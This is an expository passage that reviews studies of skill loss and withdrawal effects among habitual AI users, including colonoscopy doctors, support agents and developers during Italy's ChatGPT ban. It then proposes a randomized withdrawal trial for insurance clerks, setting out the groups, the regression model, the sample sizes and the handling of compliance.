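An hour-long trial of an AI assistant can show what people fail to learn, but not how months of regular use affect skills they already have. To find that out, researchers have to observe habitual users working without AI. The best-known observations come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterward.

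### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the same doctors did some examinations with the system and some without, depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

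| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without AI, the adenoma detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower after the system arrived than before (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If we treat the rate before the AI arrived as the never-user baseline, the on–off gap is 2.9 points and the net benefit is −3.1 points. A trial that only compared days with and without AI would have shown a gain, even though doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that published trials of such systems have overstated the gain in this way, because the doctors who worked without AI may have been used to having it. But chance could explain both the 2.9-point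 gap and the 3.1-point net loss, so the argument depends on the 6.0-point fall.

That fall has several possible explanations besides lost skill. One is that the patients changed somewhat. After the AI arrived, 45% were men, up from 38%, and the median age was 59, down from 62. Men have more adenomas and younger people have fewer, so these changes would have opposite effects on the number found. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were at least 60 made almost no difference. But the researchers could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

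The number of patients changed much more. The clinics did 795 of these examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and 1,382 in the three months after, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022. This left room for more people from the waiting list, who may have been at lower risk than the clinics' earlier patients. The doctors may also have been more rushed, although the new patients partly filled time freed from screening. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to settle this.

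The doctors can't have saved the easy cases for days without AI, because the equipment switched itself on or off according to the date.

The fall varied widely between doctors and clinics. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The clinics' rates fell by 12.1, 8.4, 3.8 and 0.8 percentage points, with the largest drops in the two clinics that had started highest. Those two may have fallen the most because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This can explain a fall in the average of all four clinics only if chance had raised that average too.

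In 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points on average. A gain that size would have taken these doctors to about 36%, but they reached 25.3% with AI. They may have searched less carefully even with the AI on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Fewer adenomas would have lowered the rate with and without AI, which would explain part of the 6-point fall.

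Even if AI use caused the whole fall, deskilling is unlikely to explain such a fast change. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Even if they had stopped searching whenever the AI was on, they would have lost about 4% of their skill in three months at the rate of forgetting that Caosun and Aral assume, but their detection rate fell by a fifth. Attention can drop much faster than skill. In a mammography study that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. A doctor who pays less attention without the AI because it will soon be back is dependent on it, but may still search as well as ever when it matters.

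The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any they missed because of the AI were probably less dangerous ones.

### Norwegian doctors after giving up the AI

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study, and added seasonal variation to the possible explanations for that study's result. A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using the AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. The less experienced doctors had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies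 before the trial, and the experienced ones more than 1,000.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI but didn't clearly keep the gain afterward. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were only 3% higher than before the AI. The unadjusted rate looks higher than before mostly because the doctors who did the most examinations in the last period were already good at finding polyps.

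The experienced doctors showed no significant loss, but the data are compatible with a drop from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. They also gained nothing measurable from the AI. If they paid little attention to it, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once the AI is gone, as a withdrawal effect would. The trial can't confirm this, because it reports a single rate for the whole last period. The experienced doctors' examinations in that period took place an average of about four months after their examinations with AI, so the overall rate could easily hide a dip in the first few weeks. Researchers would need results from several points after the doctors stopped using AI, as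 in the studies of people who quit smoking.

The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and nearly a year and a half passed on average between their first and last sets of examinations, so ordinary practice could have made up for some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after clinics introduced AI.

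### Support agents during outages

An outage is an unplanned withdrawal test. It takes the tool away even from users who would refuse to work without AI, as many of METR's developers did, and usually for reasons unrelated to their work. This lets researchers observe Y(H,0), habitual users' unaided performance. To estimate the net benefit, they also need a record of how people worked without the habit.

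Economists studied customer-support agents who received AI suggestions while chatting with customers, often about payroll, taxes or account access. The system sometimes failed for between a few minutes and a few hours. On September 10, 2020, for example, a software engineer's load test crashed it, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. The economists compared how long chats lasted during major outages with how long they lasted before the agents had AI.

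When the system was working, chats were roughly 10–15% shorter than before agents had AI. In outages a month after agents started using it, they were hardly faster than before, but in outages after three months they were faster. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, which would raise Y(H,0) above the never-user level. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month got faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

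The size of the gain is doubtful. Chats during outages were 15–25% shorter than before the AI was introduced, a larger improvement than when the system was working. It is more likely that the chats that came in during outages were easier, or that the imprecise estimates happened to be high, than that agents sped up when the AI failed. Some outages also affected only some of the agents, so part of the work counted as unaided may have been assisted. The economists also could not tell whether an agent had solved the customer's problem in a particular chat, so a short chat might mean that the agent had become more skilled or had given up.

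The difference between agents who followed the suggestions and those who ignored them is suggestive, but agents chose how closely to follow them, and those who are open to advice may also learn faster from other sources. An outage of a few hours also cannot show whether the agents would have kept their gains through a month without AI.

### What a short interruption disturbs

Suppose the clerk's AI assistant fails one morning. She spends an hour trying to reconnect, leaves two difficult claims for the next day and settles 8 instead of her usual 12. The next day she settles 14. Two of the four missing claims were delayed, and the lost hour may explain the other two, so her ability to settle claims need not have changed.

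The four-day diary study by Oh and colleagues includes several disturbances of this kind. Participants underestimated how long tasks would take. Some hesitated to ask colleagues for help because they feared being a burden, though two of those who did ask found people more helpful than the models. One participant stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Accepting a lower standard saves time, so a researcher who measured only speed might miss the change.

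All ten participants said that using language models had impeded their learning, and one called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues didn't measure anyone's performance, so we don't know whether the participants were right. Another participant said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, since she had never done one without ChatGPT. Even a four-day study can therefore lose people who expect to do badly.

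### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, and OpenAI restored access on April 28. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used public GitHub records to compare Italian developers with developers in Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the daily chance of releasing software fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered before the ban ended.

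The drop in developers' output after Italy banned ChatGPT was too sudden and brief to be explained by a loss of skill. The researchers attribute it to the time people spent getting around the ban. Italians searched much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Many developers may have been using ChatGPT again, so the recovery doesn't show that they had adapted to working without it. The drop itself is also uncertain, since three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

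The revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), reached a different conclusion after looking at more than 36,000 developers over the first four working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Overall, Italian developers' output showed no clear change, except that they closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other open tasks). Developers with newer accounts became slightly more active, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. This effect peaked after two days and then shrank. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been holding these developers back with its errors or distracting them.

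Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of the ban. They measured output by counting new projects, code changes and requests to merge those changes. Italians' output during the ban was 6.4% lower than the trend in the other countries would predict. The loss was 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. A fading withdrawal effect would produce a steady recovery, and an offset effect would produce a constant loss. Output seemed to recover and then fell again, which fits neither pattern, but the weekly estimates are too imprecise to rule out either effect.

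Developers with the newest quarter of accounts lost 15.2% of their output, while the others had no significant loss. This seems to contradict Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding that less experienced developers did more, but the studies defined experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted everyone who had joined since 2017, about half of their sample, as less experienced. They also measured whether people did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much they did. Someone who struggles without ChatGPT might well work on more days and finish less. Neither team knew which developers had used ChatGPT, so neither could compare its users with people who had never tried it.

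The loss may also be larger than it looks, because GitHub Copilot remained available and some people used VPNs to reach ChatGPT itself. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages that Copilot supported and those it did not, which suggests that few developers switched to Copilot.

When ChatGPT came back, the newest developers' output was still 8.5% below its pre-ban level, though the evidence for this is weak. If they had lost only the tool's direct help, their output should have recovered when it returned. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the ban lastingly disrupted how they worked. However, many new users are probably students, whose activity may follow a different calendar in each country.

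Whichever estimate is right, the ban provides little evidence about dependence. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so the habits the ban interrupted were new. Because French and Portuguese developers still had access, the comparison with them estimates the difference in output with and without ChatGPT. We would expect a 6.4% loss if ChatGPT had raised output by about 7% and left unaided ability unchanged.

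### What surveys and dependence scales measure

Surveys can reach people whom no outage has affected, but the answers depend on how accurately people judge themselves. The developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed, and changes in thinking are probably harder to notice.

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025. According to *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), workers who relied more on AI and had more confidence in it reported less critical thinking. When workers did think critically, they spent more of that effort on writing prompts, checking facts and adapting the AI's answers. They thought critically mainly because they feared bad outcomes, such as legal trouble.

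This evidence covers how people work with AI, not what they can do without it. Someone who accepts an AI draft of a routine memo without much thought may still write an excellent memo alone. People may also trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little critical thinking.

Gerlich surveyed more than 600 people and found that those who depended more on AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. Chalkidis and Søgaard take findings like these as a sign that overreliance raises the risk of cognitive decline. But younger participants both depended more on AI and scored lower on critical thinking. If critical thinking improves with age and young people adopt new tools sooner, greater dependence would be associated with lower scores even if AI had no effect on thinking.

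Heavy and light users can differ in more than age. People who find writing difficult have more reason to hand it over, just as people with little confidence in their arithmetic did in the British fraction experiment. Overworked people may use AI more and also have less time to think. Curious and capable people are often early adopters, which can bias a comparison in the other direction and could hide a real loss. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences researchers have measured, and few surveys include a test of ability from before people began using AI.

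Researchers have also built questionnaires to measure dependence directly. One of them, LLM-D12, covers two kinds of dependence on language models: instrumental dependency, which is reliance on a model to get things done, and relational dependency, which is a sense of having a relationship with it. Oh and colleagues chose their participants using only the instrumental questions, which give a score from 6 to 36.

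Their ten participants averaged 24. The four who used language models more than 20 times a day averaged 21.5, while the two who used them 6 to 10 times a day averaged 25.5. Because the researchers picked these ten people for frequent use and high dependence, their scores can't show how the two are related in general, but they do show that a high score doesn't require the heaviest use. The scores would be more useful if they predicted how much a person's work suffers without AI, which the diary study could not test.

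Scales of AI addiction measure skill even less directly. One widely used definition of addiction describes a behavior that brings pleasure or relieves discomfort, and that people repeatedly fail to control and continue despite serious harm. Withdrawal-like distress fits this definition, but a person can feel it without performing any worse. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey of 529 members of Chinese online knowledge communities in which emotional attachment to AI was the main predictor of addiction. A programmer with no attachment to her assistant might score low even if she can no longer trace a bug. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that AI addiction is not a formal diagnosis and that researchers have yet to validate the concept by following people over time.

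Answers to questions about discomfort are also hard to interpret, since a day without AI may be frustrating simply because the work is slower. In one of the nicotine experiments, the symptoms people reported changed without any detectable change in their attention. Feeling worse matters in itself, but reports of it are a poor substitute for a test of performance.

### Why the clinic and the support desk differ

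Experiments, field data and surveys are most consistent about the first hours or days without AI. Many people dislike working without it, and they often perform somewhat worse. The findings conflict on whether people keep their ability to work unaided. Support agents apparently became better at working without AI, while the Polish doctors apparently became worse.

Experience may be part of the reason. The newest support agents gained the most from AI, while those with more than a year in the job solved no more problems per hour with it. The Polish doctors had decades of experience and little left to learn from a system that finds polyps. But inexperience doesn't ensure that people keep what they gain. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with AI, yet afterward they performed about the same as before.

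The kind of help probably matters more. A suggested reply is an example that an agent can remember and reuse, and the customer's reaction shows whether it worked. The agents followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, so they kept judging what to say themselves. A box around a polyp shows the doctor where to look this time, but the doctor learns little from it about how to search the next bowel, and the AI takes over some of the watching. This fits the learning trials, in which people seemed to lose most when AI did the part of the work that the test later measured.

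The tasks also place different demands on attention. An agent with a customer waiting has to answer with or without AI. A doctor examining a bowel usually finds no adenoma, so a lapse in attention has no immediate consequence and the doctor may never learn of it.

Both results may partly reflect the baselines used. Support agents who never had AI also improved, from about 1.8 solved problems an hour to 2.5 over eight to ten months, so the estimate of what the others learned from AI depends on how accurately it adjusts for this ordinary progress. In Poland, the researchers had no comparable clinics without AI. If detection had also fallen in such clinics when the screening program stopped, the change in patients would be the better explanation.

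## Designing a withdrawal-controlled trial of AI assistants

Researchers could avoid the doubts about baselines in the clinic and support-desk studies by randomly assigning which habitual users give up their assistant, and for how long. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published or registered such a trial. The design described here is an untested proposal based on the caffeine and nicotine experiments.

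### The closest existing studies

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a protocol for studying people who use AI to judge whether online claims are true. Participants practice with AI, practice without it, or do something unrelated. Right afterward, those in the AI groups judge new claims, some with the tool and some without. A week or two later, everyone judges new claims unaided.

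Trattner warns that a large drop in performance when a tool is removed is not evidence of lost skill. In an invented example, an AI tool adds 20 percentage points while it is on. In a later test, people who practiced with AI and people who practiced by hand both get 70% right, so they learned equally well, while people who didn't practice get 60%. Trattner's protocol would measure what a period of practice leaves behind, but it assigns people to practice instead of recruiting people who already have a habit. A single later test also can't track a dip in performance that fades within days.

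Over about two weeks, participants in the University of Calgary study *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* go through normal use, a block they can bypass, a full block and a return to normal use. They visit the laboratory five times for thinking tasks and recordings of brain and heart activity. The study description mentions no group that keeps its access throughout. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether any improvement came from recovery or from practice at the tests.

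Other registered experiments resemble the fraction studies. Chen and Yu (2025), in *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, plan to let half of 600 people use a language model on a set of tasks. Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning*, vary the conditions under which people use assistance, then pay them for accuracy without it. Lippens and Van der Linden (2026), in *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, will test memory after access ends and whether AI's effect on productivity depends on earlier experience with it. These experiments switch AI on or off for a task, but measuring recovery from a habit takes weeks.

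### Five groups and six test days

Suppose a large insurer runs the trial with its claims clerks. The habitual users have worked with an AI assistant on most days for at least a year. The light users do the same job but have hardly used one. The researchers assign clerks at random within each population and test everyone during the same four weeks.

| Group | Before the test month | During the test month |
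|---|---|---|
| Habitual users, continuing | Use AI daily | Keep it |
| Habitual users, one day off | Use AI daily | Lose it on day 27 |
| Habitual users, four weeks off | Use AI daily | Lose it after the tests on day 0 |
| Light users, starting | Use AI daily for six months | Lose it after the tests on day 0 |
| Light users, holding off | Work without AI for six months | Continue without it |

Everyone takes an unaided test on days 0, 1, 3, 7, 14 and 28. On days 0 and 28 they then take a second test with AI. If day 0 is a Tuesday, every test falls on a working day, and the one-day group has worked a full Monday without AI before its last test.

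The tests are closest together at the start because a withdrawal effect should change fastest then. Caffeine withdrawal usually peaks within about two days, but nobody knows the time course of AI withdrawal, or whether it occurs at all. If unaided scores are still climbing between day 14 and day 28, the researchers should extend the period without the assistant.

The one-day group loses AI at the end of the month so that it and the four-week group take their last test on the same date and after the same number of earlier tests. Lin and colleagues did something similar, timing their caffeine conditions so that the men always took the tests on the tenth day. If the one-day group stopped on day 0 instead, comparing its score on day 1 with the other group's score on day 28 would mix the effects of recovery and practice at the tests.

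Lin and colleagues could put each of their 20 men through all three conditions because caffeine's effects wear off. A clerk who works unaided for a month may regain skill that she keeps when the assistant returns, so each clerk should be in only one group. The trial will therefore need many more than 20 participants.

The researchers should write the test claims themselves. METR found that many developers held some tasks back when they could choose their own, and it now lists fixed tasks among its alternatives. The researchers should also rotate matched sets of tasks between test days, as Trattner recommends, so that no day has an easier set.

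Taking six tests is also practice. Over the test month, it would give continuing users several hours of unaided work that they wouldn't normally do. To measure how much this practice helps, a random half of each group could skip the middle four tests.

A trial needs unaided tests because assisted work is a poor guide to unaided ability. In the experiment that varied the price of hints for logic puzzles, Wu and colleagues tried to predict people's final unaided scores from the phase when hints were available. The predictions were too high for people who had used hints and too low for those who had not.

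### What each comparison estimates

The day-28 results give all four quantities. The last column uses the insurance clerk's invented figures from earlier: 12 claims a day with AI, 8 on the first day without it, 9.5 after four weeks without it, and 10 for a colleague who never used it.

| Quantity | Comparison on day 28 | Claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| On–off gap | Continuing users with AI, minus one-day group without | 12 − 8 = 4 |
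| Temporary loss | Four-week group minus one-day group, both without AI | 9.5 − 8 = 1.5 |
| Lasting loss | Light users holding off, minus four-week group, both without AI | 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 |
| Net benefit | Continuing users with AI, minus light users holding off without | 12 − 10 = 2 |

The net benefit equals the gap minus both losses. Random assignment protects the estimates of the gap and the temporary loss from selection bias, since they compare habitual users with each other. The lasting loss and the net benefit also depend on comparing habitual users with other clerks, and nobody assigned clerks to those groups. If faster clerks tend to avoid AI, the lasting loss will look too large.

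To deal with this problem, the trial randomly assigns light users to start using AI or hold off. The starters' assisted score on day 0, minus the unaided score of those who held off, estimates the net benefit. The difference between the two groups' unaided scores on day 28 estimates the lasting loss. However, both estimates reflect only six months of habitual use. At the rate of forgetting that Caosun and Aral assume, about 14% of the eventual loss of skill would have occurred by then.

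The trial would thus guard against selection bias better when estimating the effects of a short habit than those of a long one. Records from before the insurer adopted AI would help check for selection in the long-habit comparison. If the habitual and light users settled claims equally fast back then, selection is a less likely explanation for a difference between them now.

Researchers who distrust the comparison with light users can instead compare continuing users with the four-week group, whose unaided work has had time to recover. In the example, the difference is 12 − 9.5 = 2.5 claims. This difference is an upper limit on the net benefit unless using AI taught the clerks something lasting, or a month of unaided work made them better at the job than they would have been without the habit.

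### A regression for the whole trial

A regression can estimate these quantities together:

score = b₀ + b₁A + b₂H + b₃AH + b₄R + error.

A is 1 when the clerk has AI during the test and 0 otherwise. H is 1 for habitual users and 0 for light users who held off. R measures recovery in unaided tests. It is always 0 for light users. For habitual users, it is 0 when they have been off AI for a day or less and rises to 1 after 28 days.

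Suppose light users settle 11.5 claims a day when they try the assistant. The clerk's figures then give these coefficients:

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 10 | Light user without AI |
| b₁ | 1.5 | What AI adds for a light user |
| b₂ | −2 | Habitual user's shortfall on the first day off |
| b₃ | 2.5 | How much more AI adds for a habitual user |
| b₄ | 1.5 | Recovery over four weeks |

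The on–off gap is b₁ + b₃ = 4, and the net benefit is b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 2. The temporary loss is b₄ = 1.5, and the lasting loss is −(b₂ + b₄) = 0.5.

The interaction, b₃, overstates dependence because it also includes skill with the assistant. Of its 2.5 claims, 2 come from the habitual user's weaker unaided work, and the other 0.5 comes from the habitual user's better use of the assistant (12 claims, against a beginner's 11.5).

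A simple choice for R is the logarithm of days since removal divided by the logarithm of 28, which puts a third of the recovery before day 3 and almost three fifths before day 7. The true curve could have another shape, and a withdrawal effect might even peak on day 3, so the main analysis should estimate a separate value for each test day. It should also include each clerk's score from before the trial, the number of tests taken so far, and separate levels for each clerk and each task, because repeated scores from one person are not independent.

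Fitted only to the light users, with H marking those who started, the same equation gives the randomized estimates for the six-month habit.

### How many people the trial needs

To compare the averages of two groups, researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 16/d².

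If clerks' daily output has a standard deviation of 2.5 claims, the temporary loss of 1.5 claims is an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.6, and 45 people per group are enough to detect it. Detecting the lasting loss of 0.5 claims, a d of 0.2, requires 400 per group, and detecting a loss half that size would require 1,600.

An effect size of d = 0.2 is a reasonable target because it matches the loss in the largest fraction experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, and a much smaller loss would matter little to most employers. Five groups of 400 require 2,000 people, so the researchers need to recruit 2,500 if a fifth drop out.

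Good baseline tests would reduce these sample sizes. If pre-trial scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them cuts the requirement to about 204 per group.

A trial needs about as many people to show that a habit causes no important loss as to show that it causes one. The researchers should decide in advance what loss is too small to matter, and conclude that any loss is negligible only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. Failing to find a significant loss isn't enough, as the British fraction experiment illustrated. With a limit of 0.2 standard deviations and no true loss, the trial would need about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that any loss is negligible.

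Other experiments of this length and size have given people AI rather than withdrawn it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomized experiment with 981 people. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe et al., 2025) reports a six-month experiment in which a random half of 7,137 workers received an AI tool.

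### What different results would mean

Each row compares habitual users' unaided scores with those of light users who held off.

| After one day off | After four weeks off | Most likely explanation | On–off gap as an estimate of net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Offset effect alone | Correct |
| Lower | Same | Withdrawal effect, disrupted routines or quickly regained skill | Too high |
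| Lower | Just as low | Deskilling or foregone learning | Too high |
| Lower | Lower, but less so | Temporary and lasting losses together | Too high |
| Higher | Higher | Using AI taught people something | Too low |
| Lower | Higher | Using AI taught people something, but stopping disrupts their work | Too high |
| Interval too wide to tell | Interval too wide to tell | Unresolved | Unknown |

In the third row, each clerk's output before she started using AI would help distinguish deskilling from foregone learning. If habitual users with AI score no higher than light users without it, the whole gap between habitual users with and without AI is withdrawal reversal, as it was for reaction time in most of the long-term caffeine experiments.

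The six-month starters might show no lasting loss while the long-term users show one. This could be because the loss takes years to develop or because people with weaker skills are more likely to become habitual users. Following the starters for longer would help decide between these explanations.

The averages may also hide differences between people. The review *Caffeine as a context-dependent metabolic, perceptual, and recovery modulator in exercise* reports that regular caffeine use does not consistently remove the benefit of a dose, and that the same dose can help one athlete and do nothing for another. AI users may vary just as much, so the researchers should plan in advance to compare groups such as new and experienced clerks.

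### Expectations without a placebo

Participants would notice if a chat assistant gave no answers, so a trial can use sham AI only when the supposed help is invisible. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues describe two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which they told some participants that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them, when no AI was involved. These participants expected to do better, and people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. That correlation may only reflect that people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

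Later experiments have had mixed results on whether belief in AI improves performance. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people with a fake AI performed better and responded faster, even when the researchers told them to expect little from it. But in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), an AI label on a computer mouse raised people's expectations without measurably improving their performance.

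The researchers can vary the assistant's quality and what people believe about it instead of using a placebo, much as Guillot and colleagues varied nicotine and what they told smokers about it. For the last assisted test, half of the continuing users would get a strong model and half a weaker one. The researchers would tell half of each group that they had the company's best model and the other half that they had an older one. If scores depend on the model but not the description, expectations explain little of the benefit. With 400 continuing users, each comparison has 200 people per group and can detect an effect of about d = 0.28. The deception would last an hour, and the researchers should explain it afterward.

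People may also do worse without AI because they expect to. In the diary study by Oh and colleagues, participants described frustrations with working without language models, but some also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it. Before day 0, half of the clerks who are about to lose AI could read about the frustrations and half about the advantages. Participants reported both, so this wouldn't require lying to the clerks. If the first group does much worse than the second on day 1, part of the apparent withdrawal effect comes from expectation.

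### Time without AI is also practice

A clerk who loses her assistant also gets four weeks of practice working without it, unlike a coffee drinker who abstains, and that practice could explain her recovery from 8 to 9.5 claims.

The researchers can separate the effect of practice from a fading withdrawal effect by withholding one kind of work from each clerk during the month but still including it in the tests. Half of the clerks might handle no flood claims and the other half no theft claims, while colleagues outside the trial take the withheld claims. Suppose output rises by 1.5 claims a day on the practiced kind and by 0.5 on the withheld kind. About 0.5 of the 1.5 gain would then come from time alone and the rest from practice.

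This split is rough because practice on theft claims probably helps with flood claims too. Some of the 0.5 may be skill that carried over, so the method tends to exaggerate the withdrawal effect. Choosing two kinds of work that have less in common would reduce this error. If the withheld kind does not improve, a fading withdrawal effect probably does not explain the recovery.

### Models that change and jobs that adapt

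The researchers should use one fixed version of the AI model throughout the test month. A milligram of caffeine stays the same, but an AI provider may replace its model several times in half a year. An open-weight model on the insurer's own computers would be the easiest to keep unchanged. Trattner also recommends archiving the instructions given to the model, its answers and its error rates.

Freezing the model for the preceding six months as well would make the starters' habit easier to describe, but it would leave them with an outdated tool and a reason to use a better one at home. A reasonable compromise is to allow upgrades before the test month, on the same day for everyone, and record them. The estimates of temporary and lasting loss should stay useful for longer than the estimate of net benefit because they compare only unaided work, though they could change if newer models lead people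 to hand over more of the job.

Employers also adapt work to the tool. The insurer may have stopped updating its manual of past cases because clerks now ask the assistant, and managers may have raised their targets. Dillon and colleagues found that regular users of the AI tool spent 31% less time on email, which they could change alone, but showed no comparable change in behavior that required coordination with others. Similarly, a clerk may return to her old methods within days of losing the assistant, but her department may need months to rebuild its shared methods.

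The insurer should restore the manual before day 0 and lower the targets for clerks who are off AI. It could also remove AI from whole teams, so that nobody has to fit in with colleagues who still have it. This would require more people because teammates' scores are correlated. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.05, each group would need 540 people instead of 400. Providing all the necessary documents with the test tasks would further reduce the influence of the workplace, and the researchers could report the clerks' ordinary output separately.

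### People who refuse or cheat

A withdrawal trial that paid everyone a modest amount would lose many of the frequent users it most needs. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users in March 2026 whether they would give up AI tools for a month in exchange for amounts from $1 to $500. They estimate that half would accept about $11, but 12% refused even $500, and frequent users wanted more than others. The choices were hypothetical, and workers with deadlines might ask for more.

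The researchers should explain all the possible assignments and obtain consent before randomizing anyone. Refusals at that stage make the sample less typical but don't make the groups differ. People who decline could still take a single paid test with and without AI, which would show whether the gap in their performance is unusually large.

Participants are also likely to cheat. U.S. Right to Know's *Blocking mobile phone internet for two weeks may boost mood* describes a randomized trial that asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Only 25.5% kept the block in place for at least 10 of the 14 days. If a quarter of the clerks gave up AI and the rest carried on as before, a true d of 0.2 would appear as 0.05, and each group would need 6,400 people. With 80% compliance, 625 per group would be enough.

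Caffeine researchers tested saliva to check that participants had abstained, and the insurer can check its assistant and network logs. Logs are better than asking people, since Wu and colleagues found that participants' reports of their AI use sometimes disagreed with the logs. Company logs miss AI use on personal phones, so the unaided tests should take place in a supervised room. Browser extensions that block AI services, which Oh and colleagues offered their participants, may help people who want to comply but forget.

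The main analysis should compare all participants by assigned group, including those who cheated. Leaving them out would undermine the randomization if they are the people who struggle most. A separate analysis can estimate the effect on people who complied.

Dropout can hide a loss in the same way. Suppose 75 of the 500 people in the four-week group leave, and the other 425 average 10 claims a day, the same as the light users. If those who left would have averaged 8, the full group's average would be 9.7, and the trial would miss a loss of 0.3 claims a day. The researchers should report how many people left each group and when, and calculate how low the average of those who left would have to be to change the conclusion.

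### What to measure

The trial should measure the quality of the work, the time it takes, persistence and the ability to catch the assistant's mistakes. Averaging these outcomes could hide opposite effects, as with caffeine. Testing all four outcomes for each of the four quantities requires 16 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 56%, so the researchers should name one main comparison in advance.

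The people who grade the quality of a clerk's work should not know which group the clerk is in. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a hospital trial in which the doctors knew whether they were using AI but the assessors did not. Blinding works well when all the work is unaided, but it is harder when graders compare unaided writing with AI prose, which they may recognize. Graders should therefore score the decision on a claim separately from the letter that explains it.

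The trial needs a clear definition of task time. People can do other work while an AI agent runs, which made it hard for some developers in METR's study to say how long a task had taken. Giving each clerk a fixed hour and counting correctly settled claims would avoid this problem.

In the fraction experiments, participants could skip problems without penalty, and whether they did probably depended partly on ability. A trial could test persistence better by paying clerks for correct answers and giving each clerk the kinds of tasks she had solved before the trial. How long she works on a difficult claim before giving up would then depend less on ability, though forgetting could still affect it.

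To test error detection, the researchers can plant mistakes in the assistant's answers. In *Bridging the experience gap*, junior anesthesiologists made their own decision about a case, consulted an AI and could then revise the decision. In five cases, the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a simulation with doctors and virtual patients, recorded how often the doctors' diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestions. Clerks could review 20 AI drafts, five of them faulty. The score should also count correct drafts they reject, because otherwise a clerk who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

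The researchers should also ask how unpleasant the work was, and keep the answers apart from performance.

### Cost and fairness

The trial would be expensive, with payments to participants totaling $1.25 million. Clerks who take all the tests would spend about eight hours on them, and those who skip the middle ones would spend four. For 2,500 people at the $50 an hour that METR paid, testing would cost $750,000. Paying $500 to each of the 1,000 people who go without AI for four weeks would add $500,000.

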